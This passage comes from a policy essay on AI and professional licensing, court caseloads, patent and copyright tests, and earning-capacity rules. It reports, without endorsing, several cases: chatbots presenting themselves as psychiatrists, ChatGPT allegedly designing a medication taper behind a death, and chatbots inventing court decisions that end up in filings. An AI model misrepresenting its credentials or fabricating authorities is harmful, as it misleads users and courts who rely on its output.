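If Nippon Life wins, AI companies might stop drafting legal documents for people in Illinois. Some of those people would go to a lawyer, but those who couldn't afford one would lose the only help they had.

The harm to users is more obvious in medical cases. Pennsylvania sued over chatbots on Character.AI that presented themselves as psychiatrists, and Ruttenberg (2026), in *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, wants every state to do the same. In California, the parents of a woman with epilepsy accuse OpenAI of effectively practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule to reduce the medication that was keeping their daughter alive.

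The parents and Nippon Life are using laws on who may practice a profession to make someone pay for harm. A clear rule on when AI companies are liable would serve that purpose better, because it could compensate victims without keeping careful companies out of the market.

### States that keep humans in charge

States have acted fastest on therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen's (2026) *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* lists only six states with laws aimed at such chatbots. It leaves out Colorado and Maine but includes Utah, which regulates these products without banning them.

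Bans on AI therapy mainly restrict what companies may offer as therapy. Illinois can fine violators up to $10,000. But people can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot about a divorce, so the bans may push them from specialized products to ones not designed for therapy.

California considered a middle course in Senate Bill 903. The bill would have required a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice (So (2026), *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*) and banned advertising chatbots as therapy (Ibarra (2026), *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in the fall (The Professions Cloud (2026), *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*).

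Requiring a human signature on AI work protects fewer jobs than it seems to, because a professional who needs two minutes to approve each piece can approve 240 in an eight-hour day. At that speed she may also miss errors.

### Utah's experiment with prescriptions

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI do licensed work. In January 2026 its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed professional had already written. The state waived rules that would have prohibited this, and the Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The trial covers 191 common drugs and excludes controlled substances. In the first phase a licensed practitioner must approve every renewal. In the second, Doctronic will check 10 percent of cases.

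Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and sent the rest to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed 91 percent of the time, and in 97 percent of cases either the first or a second doctor found the renewal appropriate. Doctors thought 31 percent of the cases the AI sent them didn't need to be sent to a doctor.

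Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 22 renewals that neither doctor supported and sent about 87 to a doctor unnecessarily. If Doctronic checks 10 percent of cases, it will probably review only two of those 22. Checking that share is enough to estimate the error rate over time but not to protect each patient.

The results come from a small sample and from Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent review. The most important comparison, how often busy doctors approve renewals they shouldn't, is missing. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no strong evidence of benefits.

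In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgment about doses, side effects and other drugs. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Their expertise is a reason to take the warning seriously, but they also belong to the professions whose exclusive rights the trial suspends.

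The state kept the trial going and set up a working group with the board. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state has since extended its trials to the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems have joined.

### Who trains the next generation?

Professional fees cover liability insurance as well as advice. They also help pay for training, because juniors do simple billable work while they learn. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills a first-year associate at $400 to $600 an hour for reviewing contracts. Without that revenue, the firm would have little reason to train her, because a rival could hire her as soon as she became useful.

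Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when this bargain survives AI. In a simple version, the firm keeps everything the junior produces until her training ends. She can leave at any time with what she has learned, so the firm must raise her skill fast enough to make staying worthwhile. If r is the yearly interest rate, the value of her output has to grow at rate r. If training lasts T years and ends when she can produce X a year, it is worth

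X × T × e^(−rT)

to the firm. This is largest when T is 1/r, and she then starts at 1/e, or about 37 percent, of a trained lawyer's output. The bargain is safe if a junior at that level can still do better than AI. In other words, a trained lawyer has to produce at least e times, or about 2.7 times, as much as a junior who can just beat AI.

Suppose a trained lawyer produces $300,000 a year, about 2.7 times as much as a junior who can produce $110,000, the best starting point for training. If AI improves until only a junior who can produce $200,000 is worth employing, that ratio drops to 1.5. The firm has to teach her much more before it can earn anything from her, the training period is 60 percent shorter, and the firm earns about a quarter less from it. The closer the ratio gets to 1, the less reason the firm has to train anyone. But if AI also doubles the trained lawyer's output to $600,000,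 the ratio is 3 and training pays as well as it did before.

A firm that stops training juniors also harms people outside the firm. In the model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), people work beside an expert to learn skills that can't be written down. If top experts use AI and take on fewer novices, each firm saves money, but fewer people in the next generation learn from the best, and the whole profession is less skilled twenty years later.

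Evidence on hiring in particular professions is patchy. The clearest sign of trouble is in accounting. In August 2025 Business Insider reported that PwC's American firm planned to hire about a third fewer new associates by 2028, partly because of AI and partly because work was moving overseas. Law graduates were still finding jobs, with about 93 percent of the class of 2024, a record, employed ten months after graduating. But that class graduated before AI was nearly as capable as it is now, and firms often make offers a year or two in advance.

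New doctors are better protected. They must train in a hospital before they can practice alone, and Medicare pays hospitals more than $15 billion a year toward the cost of that training. Hospitals therefore have a reason to keep training doctors even if AI does much of the trainees' paperwork.

### Does licensing protect the wages that others rely on?

Licenses protect jobs in recessions. *Licensure as a Credential* (Blair and Chung, 2024) found that licensed workers' job losses in the Great Recession and the COVID-19 recession were 0.8 to 1 percentage point, or 27 percent, smaller than those of unlicensed workers. But recessions are a poor test of whether licenses protect jobs from AI, because a recession doesn't give employers a cheaper way to do the work.

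*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) scores 923 occupations by how well AI could do the work and by the risks of letting it. It suggests that rules limit automation more than technology does, and concludes that "compliance friction" protects most of the occupations. Business intelligence analysts, whose work resembles our analyst's, have one of the highest scores for automation. The scores are a model's estimates and do not measure actual job losses.

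Licensing probably slows displacement, which helps banks and tax authorities in the short run, but it is an expensive way to help them. Suppose a new law required a licensed human to write the analyst's reports. Her employer would pay an extra $120,000 a year, which would preserve about $20,000 of federal revenue. She would keep her home and most of the $120,000, but the economy would lose whatever she could have produced in another job.

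Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing raises pay for the people in an occupation but reduces their number, so the occupation's total pay falls by about 16 percent. People kept out by licensing also compete for other jobs. A study by Dodini, summarized in Reason's *Study Finds Occupational Licensing Laws Depress Wages in Other Industries*, finds that when the share of licensed workers with similar skills is 10 percentage points higher, earnings are 1.6 to 2.3 percent lower across all occupations.

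Licensing matters most for people who have to change careers. An analyst replaced by AI might want to become an accountant or a nurse, and she would need a license for either. For this reason, Routledge, of the Archbridge Institute, argues that anxious workers need fewer licensing requirements.

Licenses also protect established professionals better than beginners. One licensed professional can sign off on the work of ten juniors or of an AI system, so a firm can replace the juniors with AI without breaking any rule.

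### What could replace the old license?

States could license AI systems directly. Testing a system would cost little per customer, since one exam would cover millions of them. But a company can change its model every month, whereas a lawyer stays much the same after passing the bar exam. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* suggests certifying the whole process by which people and AI produce the advice. That would also catch professionals who sign the AI's advice without reading it. Large AI companies might welcome expensive tests that kept smaller rivals out, much as Friedman thought professions used licensing to keep out competitors.

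Utah's regulatory sandbox gives approved companies custom rules for one to three years, which lets the state learn from real use before it changes the law. Texas and Wyoming have similar programs, according to one of Doctronic's founders. Licensing boards might take much longer to act on their own. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, who wrote a book on the boards, argues in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025) that they are slow to adapt to technology. But a sandbox depends on reliable evidence, and a company that reviews its own results has an incentive to make them look good.

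Under certification, anyone could sell advice, but only people or AI systems that had passed a test could use the professional title. The Center for Growth and Opportunity favors certification over mandatory licenses. The Institute for Justice estimates that a license raises earnings four to six times as much as certification does. Certification suits work like tax returns and simple contracts, where an AI or online reviews can help customers choose. It is riskier where a mistake can kill, as the midwives' history suggests, or where it hurts someone who didn't choose the adviser.

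Strict liability would make an AI company pay for harm its advice caused, even if it had been careful. Suppose an AI lawyer costs $20 per case, and one case in 1,000 goes wrong and costs the client $10,000. The company would need $10 more per case to cover these losses, so the price would be about $30, still far less than a human lawyer charges. If the typical loss were $1 million, the extra cost would be $1,000 per case and the company might refuse the work, which would help show which tasks still need a person. Courts would have to decide whether the AI's advice caused the loss, and small companies would have to carry insurance so that victims could collect.

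The professional who signs could be strictly liable instead. Clients would have a local, insured person to sue, but she would charge them for the risk of errors in a system she didn't build and can't fix. The company that trained the AI can reduce errors for every customer at once, so it usually makes more sense for that company to bear most of the liability.

None of these reforms would train anyone. Medicine uses public money to pay for training, and other professions could do the same. Suppose a junior lawyer costs her firm $100,000 a year but, with AI available, her work is worth only $40,000. A subsidy of $60,000 a year would make her worth hiring. Providing that subsidy for three years to each of the roughly 38,000 people who graduate from American law schools annually would cost about $6.8 billion a year. A charge on large law firms could pay for part of it, since they benefit when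 somebody else trains the lawyers they hire.

The risk is that the subsidy trains people for jobs that AI will also take. Funding places for three years at a time and reviewing their number as firms' demand for senior lawyers changes would limit the waste. Cutting places too early would be harder to undo than funding too many, because it takes a decade or more to train a senior lawyer.

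## Which courts, agencies and legal tests rely on mental work being costly?

Courts and agencies that must consider whatever people send them rely on the cost of preparing a case to keep the number of cases manageable. Licensing lawyers has helped keep that cost high, and many people who can't afford a lawyer give up. AI can now draft a complaint or an appeal for almost nothing, and people without lawyers are filing many more lawsuits. Patent and copyright law rely on human thought in a different way, as a test of what to protect.

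### When is a claim worth filing?

In the standard economic model, a person sues if the chance of winning times the award is greater than the cost of suing. Suppose a lawyer charges $5,000 to prepare a federal lawsuit, and the court charges its usual $405 filing fee. If AI cuts the drafting cost to $50, the total cost falls from $5,405 to $455.

| Claim | Chance of winning | Award | Average value | Worth filing |
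|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal for reporting fraud | 40% | $150,000 | $60,000 | Before and after |
| Unpaid overtime, with good records | 80% | $4,000 | $3,200 | Only after |
| Small but clear billing error | 90% | $1,000 | $900 | Only after |
| Weak discrimination claim | 3% | $100,000 | $3,000 | Only after |
| Far-fetched claim for a huge sum | 0.2% | $500,000 | $1,000 | Only after |

The old price of legal work kept out strong claims for small sums as well as weak claims for large ones. The overtime claim and the weak discrimination claim are worth almost the same on average, so a fee that stops one will usually stop the other. Lawyers who work for a share of the award bring some claims that clients couldn't pay for, but they would lose money doing $5,000 of work for a third of $4,000.

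Suing pays only if the chance of winning is at least the cost divided by the award. For a $100,000 award, that minimum falls from 5.4 to about 0.5 percent. For a $4,000 award, even someone certain to win used to lose money by suing, and now an 11 percent chance is enough.

The model leaves out the burden a lawsuit puts on everyone else. A plaintiff who spends $455 may force the other side to spend thousands on a lawyer, and a judge has to read what both sides file. The model also assumes that people know their chances of winning. A chatbot that wrongly tells someone her case is strong could lead her to sue over a claim worth less than $455.

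*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) models the choice between hiring a lawyer and filing alone. People hire a lawyer if the benefit is greater than the price. If AI reduces that benefit by an amount a, the share of people who file alone rises by roughly a × f(p), where f(p) measures how many people had a benefit close to the lawyer's price p. The increase should therefore be largest in simple cases, where many people were already managing without a lawyer, and small in areas like patent disputes.

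### More people are suing without lawyers

American federal court records fit that prediction. From 2005 to 2022, about 11 percent of civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, involved someone without a lawyer. Shah and Levy find that the share reached 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025, and that the yearly number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 to 41,490. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers. It was steep in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, and there was almost none in patent and securities cases.

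Lawyers filed about as many cases as before, so most of the new plaintiffs probably would not otherwise have sued. But some may have dropped their lawyers while other people hired lawyers, which would leave the number of cases filed by lawyers the same.

Neither Shah and Levy nor Cohen-Sasson, who analyzed about 2.8 million filings in *The New Pro Se* (2026), claims to have proved that AI caused the increase, but the timing is suggestive. In Cohen-Sasson's data, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 3 points a year afterward. One would expect a gradual acceleration as more people learned to use the tools. Local causes are unlikely to explain the increase, because filings in fiscal 2025 exceeded the highest earlier year in all but six states.

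Factors other than AI also increase caseloads in some places. Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that Colorado's federal court expects its civil caseload to double this year, partly because of petitions from detained immigrants. In Australia, Federal Court proceedings involving people without lawyers rose from 477 to 861 in a year, but EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) notes that the court's figures don't link the rise to AI.

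The text of the complaints is more direct evidence. Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year through a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 filed from 2019 to 2022 and 18 percent of those filed in early 2026. The sample includes complaints filed by lawyers and probably underrepresents those filed by people without lawyers.

AI detectors can be very unreliable, however. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes one that flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The researchers then calibrated their detectors against filings that judges had found to contain invented material and filings written before ChatGPT. They still found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 Santa Clara complaints they examined.

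Federal judges now have much more to read. In the spring of 2025, cases involving someone without a lawyer generated 158 percent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. The number of such cases had nearly doubled, and each produced 38 percent more entries on average. Cases with lawyers on both sides produced 23 percent more entries each, so easier drafting seems to be adding work in these cases too.

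These cases are not taking longer to finish, at least as measured by the share that end within 180 days. But only Congress can add federal judgeships, and the judiciary's interim guidance bars judges from using AI to draft opinions.

### Are the new cases worse?

The new cases don't look much weaker than the old ones. Among cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy find that settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, and dismissals by judges from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. That is about 2.5 extra dismissals for each extra settlement, compared with about three per settlement before. A settlement doesn't prove a claim was good, because a company may pay a few thousand dollars to avoid a larger legal bill. Outright wins remain below 1 percent.

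Cohen-Sasson finds that complaints probably written with AI do somewhat worse. He scored civil rights and similar complaints for signs of AI writing, using variation in sentence length, the number of words typical of AI and variety of vocabulary. Courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the complaints with high scores and 53.6 percent of the others, even though the high-scoring complaints cited more law. These made up about a sixth of the cases he compared, so they would raise the overall dismissal rate by a little over one point, which is small enough to fit Shah and Levy's result.

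The comparison doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse, because people who would never have written a complaint without it may have weaker claims to begin with. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79 percent of the people who filed high-scoring complaints were first-time filers, compared with 70 percent of the others.

The share of plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent, so the new plaintiffs aren't mainly poor people who were previously shut out. But the number with a waiver rose by about 30 percent because so many more people filed. Cohen-Sasson also points out that more people win when filings rise and the win rate stays constant, and that some plaintiffs value being heard even if they lose.

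### Longer waits at British tribunals

Delay is easier to see in Britain, where employment tribunals decide disputes such as unfair dismissal and workers pay no fee to file. *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims* (Young, 2026) reports that the tribunals received 14,000 claims from individual workers between April and June 2026, 28 percent more than a year earlier, and closed 6,100. At that rate, the 70,000 claims still open would take almost three years to clear even if nobody filed another. Legal Futures' *Employment Tribunal backlogs hit new highs as receipts rise and disposals fall* reports that the average time from claim to conclusion was 59.6 weeks in April, nearly three months longer than a year before.

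AI can't be the whole explanation, because the tribunals were already falling behind. In the same quarter a year earlier, they received about 10,900 individual claims and closed about 6,500, so the backlog was growing by roughly 4,400 a quarter. It now grows by about 7,900. Most of that increase comes from the extra claims, and about 400 comes from the tribunals closing fewer.

There is little evidence about why claims rose. According to Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom*, one in three British employers that had seen disputes increase called AI-written complaints a significant cause. But employers can't tell whether a worker would have complained anyway. In EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026), judges describe the evidence that AI makes claims more complicated as anecdotal.

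Later figures will be even harder to interpret, because the time limit for most claims doubled to six months in October and many more workers will be able to claim unfair dismissal from January 2027. These changes can't directly explain a rise that happened before July.

### Invented cases

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, and people cite them in court filings. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited at least six nonexistent cases. The researcher Damien Charlotin has collected rulings on such filings since 2025 in *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes only cases where a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed.

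Ochsner, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, reported a list of 712 cases in December 2025, when five or six new ones were appearing each day. The list had 1,455 by May 17, 2026, and 2,184 by October 10, according to the legal technology company Vaquill, so the pace has stayed at about five a day all year. AI may be inventing fewer cases per filing as more people use it, or judges may no longer write about every fake.

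About 60 percent of the U.S. cases Charlotin had listed by June involved people without lawyers and 40 percent involved lawyers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *Who Checks the Citations* (2026) notes that people without lawyers stand to gain the most from AI but are the least able to check it, because they can't use commercial legal databases. The checking then falls to the opposing lawyer and the judge. Lawyers for mortgage companies report finding both fake citations and long-discredited arguments in such suits, according to Lee's *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (2026).

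Fake citations are the easiest mistake to catch in AI legal work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes gave up points their client could have defended, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. Only someone who knows the case is likely to spot a dropped argument, and a person without a lawyer may never learn that she lost because of it.

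### Comments, records requests and appeals

American agencies must let the public comment on most proposed rules and must respond to significant points. Mass-produced comments threatened this process before AI chatbots were widely available. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fake, including 7.7 million that a single college student submitted under invented names. Software can easily group identical comments, but AI can word each one differently, so an agency may have to read much more before it knows that a thousand people are making the same point.

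US federal agencies received about 1.5 million records requests in fiscal 2024, a quarter more than the year before. The increase is weak evidence of an AI effect because a large share of the requests came from people seeking their own immigration files. In England, a service called Objector sells AI-drafted objections to building projects for £45, but official statistics cover only planning applications and decisions and don't count objections.

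Appeals against British benefit decisions reached their highest level since 2019–20 in spring 2026, according to *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026*. The tribunals also decided more of them than a year earlier, so an office can do more work when demand rises.

Health insurance shows how many valid claims people may have given up because appealing took so much effort. The research group KFF found that in 2023, patients with plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, appealed fewer than one in 100 denied claims, and insurers reversed 44 percent of the denials they reconsidered. People with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate would fall if everyone did. But even at 20 percent, millions of patients would have gone without money their insurer owed them or paid bills they didn't owe.

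### Who loses access under each remedy?

Higher fees would reduce filings, but they would mainly remove claims for small sums. Britain introduced employment tribunal fees of up to £1,200 in 2013. Claims fell by about two thirds, and a smaller share succeeded. The Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they blocked access to justice. A deposit that the court returns once a claim passes a first review would be fairer to people with good claims, but they would still need the cash in advance.

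British employment judges can already order a deposit of up to £1,000 for an allegation that has little chance of success. These deposits target weak claims better than a fee that everyone pays, but a judge has to read the claim first.

Page limits would save reading time, but they wouldn't stop someone from filing more motions. They would be hardest on people with complicated cases and on people who don't use AI, since AI can easily cut 40 pages to ten and a person writing alone may struggle to do it. A limit on filings per person would mostly miss the new plaintiffs, who are largely filing for the first time.

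Most federal district courts require lawyers to disclose whether they used AI. Disclosure alone does little to help judges because good and terrible briefs may include the same statement, and it could prejudice judges against people who had no help besides AI. A duty to check citations addresses the actual harm. UNC Law Library describes a new state court rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

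Courts could do part of this check themselves. The nonprofit Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, offers a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database. A court could run every filing through the tool and ask the filer about any citation that isn't found. Rejecting the filing automatically would be a mistake, because the database is missing some real decisions. The tool also can't determine whether a real case supports the argument.

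Identity checks would have stopped most of the fake net neutrality comments. They would not stop real people from sending AI-written comments, and they would not help in court, where plaintiffs normally give their names. They would also discourage people who have reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee criticizing her own industry or an immigrant afraid of the government.

Some judges have responded by making particular orders harder to get. In June, British employment judges issued guidance stressing the demanding test for interim relief, an order that keeps some dismissed workers on the payroll until their case is decided (Dino (2026), in *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims*). Workers who can't go a year without pay, particularly whistleblowers, have the most to lose.

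AI could also help courts decide faster. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 Los Angeles debt cases that creditors won because the people they sued never responded. They found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and another 10 percent should have ended in a smaller one. In tests, AI assistance cut reviewers' errors by up to 62 percent and their time by up to 34 percent. Such assistance would help defendants who never responded, many of whom probably didn't know how.

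But saving 34 percent of the time would let the same staff handle only about 50 percent more cases. British employment tribunals would have to close 130 percent more individual claims just to keep up with new ones, so they would need more judges as well.

Using AI to rank or sort claims is riskier than using it to find documents, because the AI might favor polished writing, which is now easy to produce, over a confused handwritten account of a serious injury. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges, lower courts or even a new court that sorts them mostly with AI. Plaintiffs would need a real chance to have a person reconsider the decision, and many would use it.

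American courts differ on how far to go in using generative AI. Most of California's 58 superior courts allow it in their own work, according to California Courts' *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (2026). Martin's *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026) proposes a secure system, controlled by the judiciary, where federal judges could test the best models.

### What is obvious to someone with AI?

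American patent law does not protect an invention that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. This imaginary person knows everything published on the subject but has only ordinary creativity. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an invention may be obvious if there were only a limited number of predictable solutions and good reason to try them.

Suppose one of 5,000 possible mixtures makes an excellent coating, and a chemist can test ten a week. Finding it could take her almost ten years, so nobody would call the search routine. If AI narrows the list to 20, she can test them all in two weeks, and an ordinary chemist can now find the same coating.

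Under the statute, how someone made an invention doesn't affect whether they can patent it, so using AI doesn't disqualify the chemist. The result depends on whether the imaginary person of ordinary skill has AI too. The law professor Ryan Abbott has argued that once inventive machines are in standard use, the test should assume that she does, and that eventually almost everything would become obvious. In 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office asked the public how AI should change the test.

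Both answers have drawbacks. If the imaginary chemist has no AI, companies can patent thousands of things that any real chemist with AI could find in a fortnight, and charge others for using them. If she has the best AI, companies may stop investing in products that are cheap to invent but expensive to test, such as drugs. Other rules could protect that investment. For example, American law already gives a drug with a new active ingredient about five years before generic rivals can rely on its maker's test data, however easy the drug was to find.

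Any change would be gradual because examiners and courts judge an invention by what was obvious when the inventor applied, so better AI in 2026 doesn't invalidate a 2015 patent.

Patent law also requires a human inventor. The US federal appeals court for patents confirmed this in 2022, and Britain's Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023, in cases brought by Stephen Thaler, who had named his AI system as the inventor. In November 2025 the US Patent Office issued guidance that treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. Under that guidance, inventorship depends on whether a person formed a definite idea of the complete invention.

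If the chemist asks AI for a good coating and it supplies the whole recipe, she may not meet that standard, and then nobody can patent the coating. But the patent office generally accepts the inventors named on an application, so the question will mostly come up when a rival challenges a patent in court. This gives companies a reason to keep few records of what the AI contributed.

### Does a work need a human author?

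US copyright requires some creativity, and effort alone isn't enough. In 1991 the Supreme Court therefore refused to protect a telephone directory's listings, however much work had gone into collecting them. American courts also require that the creativity be human. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against Stephen Thaler, who had tried to register a picture with his AI system as its author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026.

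The harder cases involve people who use AI without claiming that it is the author. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing prompts does not by itself give a person enough control over the result to be its author, but that she can own what she adds, such as her edits or her arrangement of the material. British law has been more generous since 1988, giving 50 years of protection to computer-generated works with no human author and treating whoever made the arrangements for a work as its author. In 2024 the British government proposed ending this protection.

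The company that replaced its $150,000 analyst owned the copyright in the reports she wrote. Under the American rule, it may own none in the reports AI writes, so a competitor who obtained one could republish it. The company can forbid its clients by contract to share the reports, but the contract doesn't bind a stranger who finds a copy. If the company sells research to the public, it has a reason to keep someone on staff who substantially rewrites what the AI produces.

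## Which legal rules measure people by what they could earn?

Courts and government agencies estimate earning capacity when they compensate accident victims, set child support, decide disability claims, approve bankruptcy plans and choose skilled migrants. They mostly rely on past pay or old job surveys, so their estimates will be too high for someone whose occupation has just lost value. Who loses from that mistake depends on the rule. No published ruling appears to have changed such an estimate because of AI, so predictions rest mainly on the wording of the rules.

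### A whole career in one payment

Suppose a careless driver injures the $150,000 analyst so badly that she can never work again. He or his insurer owes her the pay she would have earned, usually as a lump sum. Forensic economists, who estimate such losses for courts, project her earnings over her remaining working life, add benefits, apply a rate of wage growth and convert the total to its value today. One economist called this the standard method in a case described in Expert Witness Profiler's *Economics Expert Allowed to Opine on Historic Losses*. Leaving out benefits, the lump sum is

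W × (1 + g) / (r − g) × [1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + r))ⁿ]

where W is her yearly pay, g is wage growth, r is the interest she can earn on the money and n is the number of working years she has lost. The table uses 25 years and 4 percent interest.

| What the court assumes about her pay | Lump sum |
|---|---|
| It grows 3 percent a year | $3.3 million |
| It grows 1 percent a year | $2.6 million |
| It grows 3 percent a year, but after five years AI forces her into work that pays 40 percent as much | $1.8 million |

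A court that gave the last outcome a one-in-four chance would award about $2.9 million.

The number of years comes from work-life tables, which show how long people of a given age, sex and education stay in the labor force on average. *Loss duration; life expectancy; and worklife expectancy*, in *Determining Economic Damages*, uses tables for 2012 to 2017. They group people by education, so an analyst and a nurse of the same age and sex with bachelor's degrees get the same number. Unemployed people who are looking for work count as part of the labor force, so even newer tables could miss much of a profession's decline. Estimates of wage growth are also old. *The Importance of Wage Growth Assumptions in Calculating Economic Damages* (Macpherson and Even, 2018) uses data up to 2015 to estimate how pay rises with age in seven education groups.

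William Rogers, writing in *The Forecast* (2026), the newsletter of the National Association of Forensic Economics, expects such estimates to include AI's effects eventually. He thinks including them now would be largely speculative, because AI might raise the value of people's skills instead of lowering it. American evidence rules also make speculation hard to use in court, since the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony rests on sufficient data and reliable methods.

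A court would therefore probably award the analyst about $3.3 million. If AI then replaced most analysts, the insurer would have paid about $1.5 million too much. If the court instead relied on a gloomy forecast that proved wrong, the analyst would be short of money for the rest of her life, because she normally can't return to court for more.

AI can also make awards larger. If a roofer earning $70,000 injures his back, the defendant may argue that he could do clerical work for $40,000 and has lost only $30,000 a year. If AI does the clerical work, he has lost up to $70,000 a year.

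The forecasts are longest for children. In *CCC v Sheffield Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2026), the UK Supreme Court considered a girl who suffered a severe brain injury at birth in 2015 and is expected to live to 29. It overturned a 1982 precedent and let her claim for the working years she will lose by dying early. English courts multiply a yearly loss, after tax and living costs, by a number based on actuarial tables. The two sides agreed that she would probably have worked until she was 68, in 2083. They based her likely earnings before 29 partly on the jobs of her mother and aunts. Lady Rose, who dissented, objected that defendants would pay more when a child's family was successful, while courts might use average earnings when it wasn't, according to New Law Journal's *‘Lost years’ precedent overturned* (2026). Relatives' careers are a weaker guide to a child's future earnings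 if AI changes what those careers pay, though the case wasn't about AI.

### Child support based on a lost salary

Child support usually depends on the parents' incomes. If a state's guideline sets support for one child at 17 percent of gross pay, the analyst pays $2,125 a month. After AI replaces her and she takes a job at $60,000, the same percentage comes to $850. But a judge who thinks she could earn more may "impute" a higher income to her. If the judge imputes her old salary, she will still owe $2,125 a month, more than 42 percent of her actual pay before tax.

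The Colorado Court of Appeals' *Parental Resp Conc EGS* (2025) sets out a fairly typical test. A parent's potential income is what she could earn in a full-time job that fits her "demonstrated earning ability". Courts use this figure only if she is voluntarily out of work or unreasonably passes up better-paid work she could get. California requires proof that a parent has both the ability and the opportunity to earn the money, according to Divorce.law's *Imputed Income* (2026). Under either test, an analyst who can't find analyst jobs should pay support based on $60,000.

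Judges often look at past pay, however. *Unemployed Dad Must Pay Support Based on Imputed Income* describes a Tennessee court that found a father willfully unemployed, considered his income over 14 years of marriage and imputed $252,000 a year to him. Court News Ohio describes a court that used a former railroad employee's potential income even though he had lost his job in a reorganization and the pandemic had made jobs scarce. In the Illinois Appellate Court's *In re Marriage of Brown* (2026), a father argued that $100,000 was the wrong figure because it came from a job he had lost almost seven years earlier.

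Waiting to ask for a lower support order also costs the paying parent money. Marble's *Calculating child support payments for unemployed parents* (2024) explains that an order stays in force until a court changes it, and that a parent usually has to show a "substantial and continuing" change in income. Federal law prevents courts from reducing payments that fell due before the parent asked for a change. If the analyst hopes to find another job at her old salary and waits nine months to ask, she will owe about $11,500 more than the guideline would have required on her new pay.

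If judges too readily accept AI as an excuse for low earnings, the child receives too little support. Overestimating earning capacity can also hurt the spouse who receives alimony. A judge may reduce payments to a former bookkeeper because she could return to bookkeeping at $45,000 a year. If AI has eliminated most of those jobs, she gets neither the salary nor the full alimony.

### Disability and the jobs that still exist

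To get Social Security disability benefits, an applicant must have a long-lasting condition that keeps her from doing her recent work or any other substantial work that exists in significant numbers in the national economy. That other work doesn't have to exist near her home, and no employer has to be willing to hire her. In 2022, 36 percent of denials in the disability insurance program rested on a finding that the applicant could do other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations* (2025).

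To decide what other work a disability applicant could do, the Social Security Administration relies mainly on the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which the Labor Department last updated in 1991. In simpler cases, officials look up the applicant's age, education, experience and physical capacity in a table that gives the decision. Under the table, a 40-year-old who can't read and can only do seated work is not disabled. The table relies on a count of about 200 unskilled seated occupations from a 1966 publication. In other cases, officials can generally deny a claim by naming three occupations the applicant could do.

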